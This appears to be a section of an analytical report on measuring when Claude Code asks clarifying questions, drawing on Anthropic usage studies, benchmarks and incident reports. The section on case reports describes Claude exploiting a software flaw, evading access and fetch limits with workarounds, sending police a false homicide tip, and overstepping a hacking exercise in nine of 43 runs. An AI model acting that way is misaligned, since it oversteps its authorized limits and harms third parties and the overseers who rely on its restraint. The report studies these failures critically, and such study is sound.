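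### What the counts can't show

Claude asked a question on 16.4% of turns on complex goals, but nobody knows how many of the turns on complex goals needed one. If 30% did, Claude missed at least 45% of the occasions. If only 5% did, more than two thirds of its questions were needless. HiL-Bench can distinguish these cases because its annotators wrote down every blocker, but in records of use, a session in which Claude guessed wrongly and the user didn't notice looks the same as one in which nothing was missing.

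The counts also cover only sessions with a user present. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of the later study too, and describes it as a substantial share of activity. The earlier study also looked at other settings, using nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was therefore lower on complex work in these products, although Claude Code sessions had more questions on such work. The two measures differ, since involvement includes approving actions, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply the Claude Code figures to agents in general.

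Even within Claude Code, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a typical wrong guess wastes little of the user's time before they see it. The longest turns are closer to the long tasks that worry researchers, and the top one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude asked questions in those turns.

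Claude's classifications are another weak point. Anthropic's staff checked them against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading users' sessions. The company also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions, so it has an interest in finding that Claude does. That is no reason to think the counts are wrong, and Anthropic is candid about their limits, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

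Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's own questions. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data for them. Researchers could use the same arrangement to count sessions in which a user corrected an assumption Claude had made without asking. That count would give a lower limit on how often Claude failed to ask a question it should have asked.

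### When the product changes what a question means

By default, Claude Code's harness used to show the user an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts and that, over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

If each prompt takes 1 unit of the user's attention and the user refuses 7% of the time, each refusal must prevent more than 14 units of harm on average for the prompts to be worthwhile. That might be true of commands that delete a database, but not of most file edits. The 93% approval rate overstates how often users wanted the action, because some approved without reading the prompt.

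Auto mode has classifiers make many of these decisions instead of the user. It is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Experienced users were already approving every action automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and they interrupted more often.

*Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a July 2026 release with a 60-second timer, after which the agent could carry on without the user's answer to its question. A user who stepped away might return to find that Claude had asked the right question and then guessed the answer. Counting questions would not distinguish this from a case where Claude waited for the reply, so counts from before and after such a change aren't comparable.

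### Who supplies the missing details

In the study of 400,000 sessions, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

This division suggests that people supply most of what an agent can't find in the code, but the study doesn't show when they supplied it. A user might specify a report's format in the first message, in answer to a question, or by rejecting a draft in the wrong format. In each case, the user has made the decision. Claude made 30% of the planning decisions, but not all of these were guesses, because people often leave a choice to the agent when they don't mind how it turns out.

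Claude took the most actions between user messages when it also made the plans. It took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. If Claude misunderstood the user in the first kind of session, it would have taken more actions based on the mistake before anyone could correct it.

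Sessions went better when users knew their subject. Anthropic found firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the kind of work and its value. Novices may leave out details that an expert would know to include, in which case better questions from the agent could narrow the gap. Anthropic didn't test this explanation. The expertise rating depends partly on how precisely users word their instructions, so expertise and precise wording are hard to separate in these data.

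### Case reports of agents that didn't stop

Usage counts give little information about the rare cases in which an agent should have stopped but didn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

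Another case resembles the experiments on missing limits. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled it in, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

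According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid filling in forms in general. Similarly, in the coding tasks, Claude Code overstepped only when the request omitted the authorized scope. The omission is a weak excuse here, because few people would think that permission to try out web pages includes giving the police false evidence. Since this was an automated test, probably nobody was available to answer a question, but Claude should still have skipped the form, so failing to stop is a separate failure from failing to ask.

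Cases like these can't show how often agents fail to stop. Anthropic reported them because something had gone wrong. A run in which Claude reached a paywall and gave up produces no incident, so the reported incidents would look much the same whether Claude stopped at half of all restrictions or nearly all.

The rate of incidents per record depends on which records are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. It found three in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found those three and a fourth that the first search had missed, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which Claude had no internet access and couldn't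 have broken into anything.

Measuring how often an agent oversteps requires a fixed set of runs in which it had the opportunity to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a set. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 43 times on a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%) it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. This rate comes from one exercise, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and can't be used to estimate how often Claude oversteps in an office.

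### Why products and test harnesses give different ask rates

A model can ask often in a product and seldom in a test without any change in its judgment. For the agent that is 70% sure which list "the team" means, a correct answer is worth 4.5. If the user is at the keyboard and asking subtracts 1 from that value, the agent should ask. If it is running in a test where nobody will reply, asking gains nothing and the agent should guess. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would have an ask rate of 100% in the first setting and zero in the second.

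The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. AM-Bench found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro asked in 47% of runs in one harness and 3% in another. In an interactive product, every turn ends with a message to the user, so Claude can ask a question by ending its turn. In many test harnesses, the same message would end the run.

Claude Code has produced both kinds of result. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, it seldom used its built-in question function with default settings, even though each task had several blockers. Anthropic's records count turns that end in a question, presumably including questions Claude typed as ordinary text. They also include offers of a choice between approaches, which wouldn't necessarily resolve any of HiL-Bench's blockers. The model versions and tasks differed too. Claude Code could therefore have asked real users questions regularly and still have missed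 most of the gaps that Trinh and colleagues put in their tasks.
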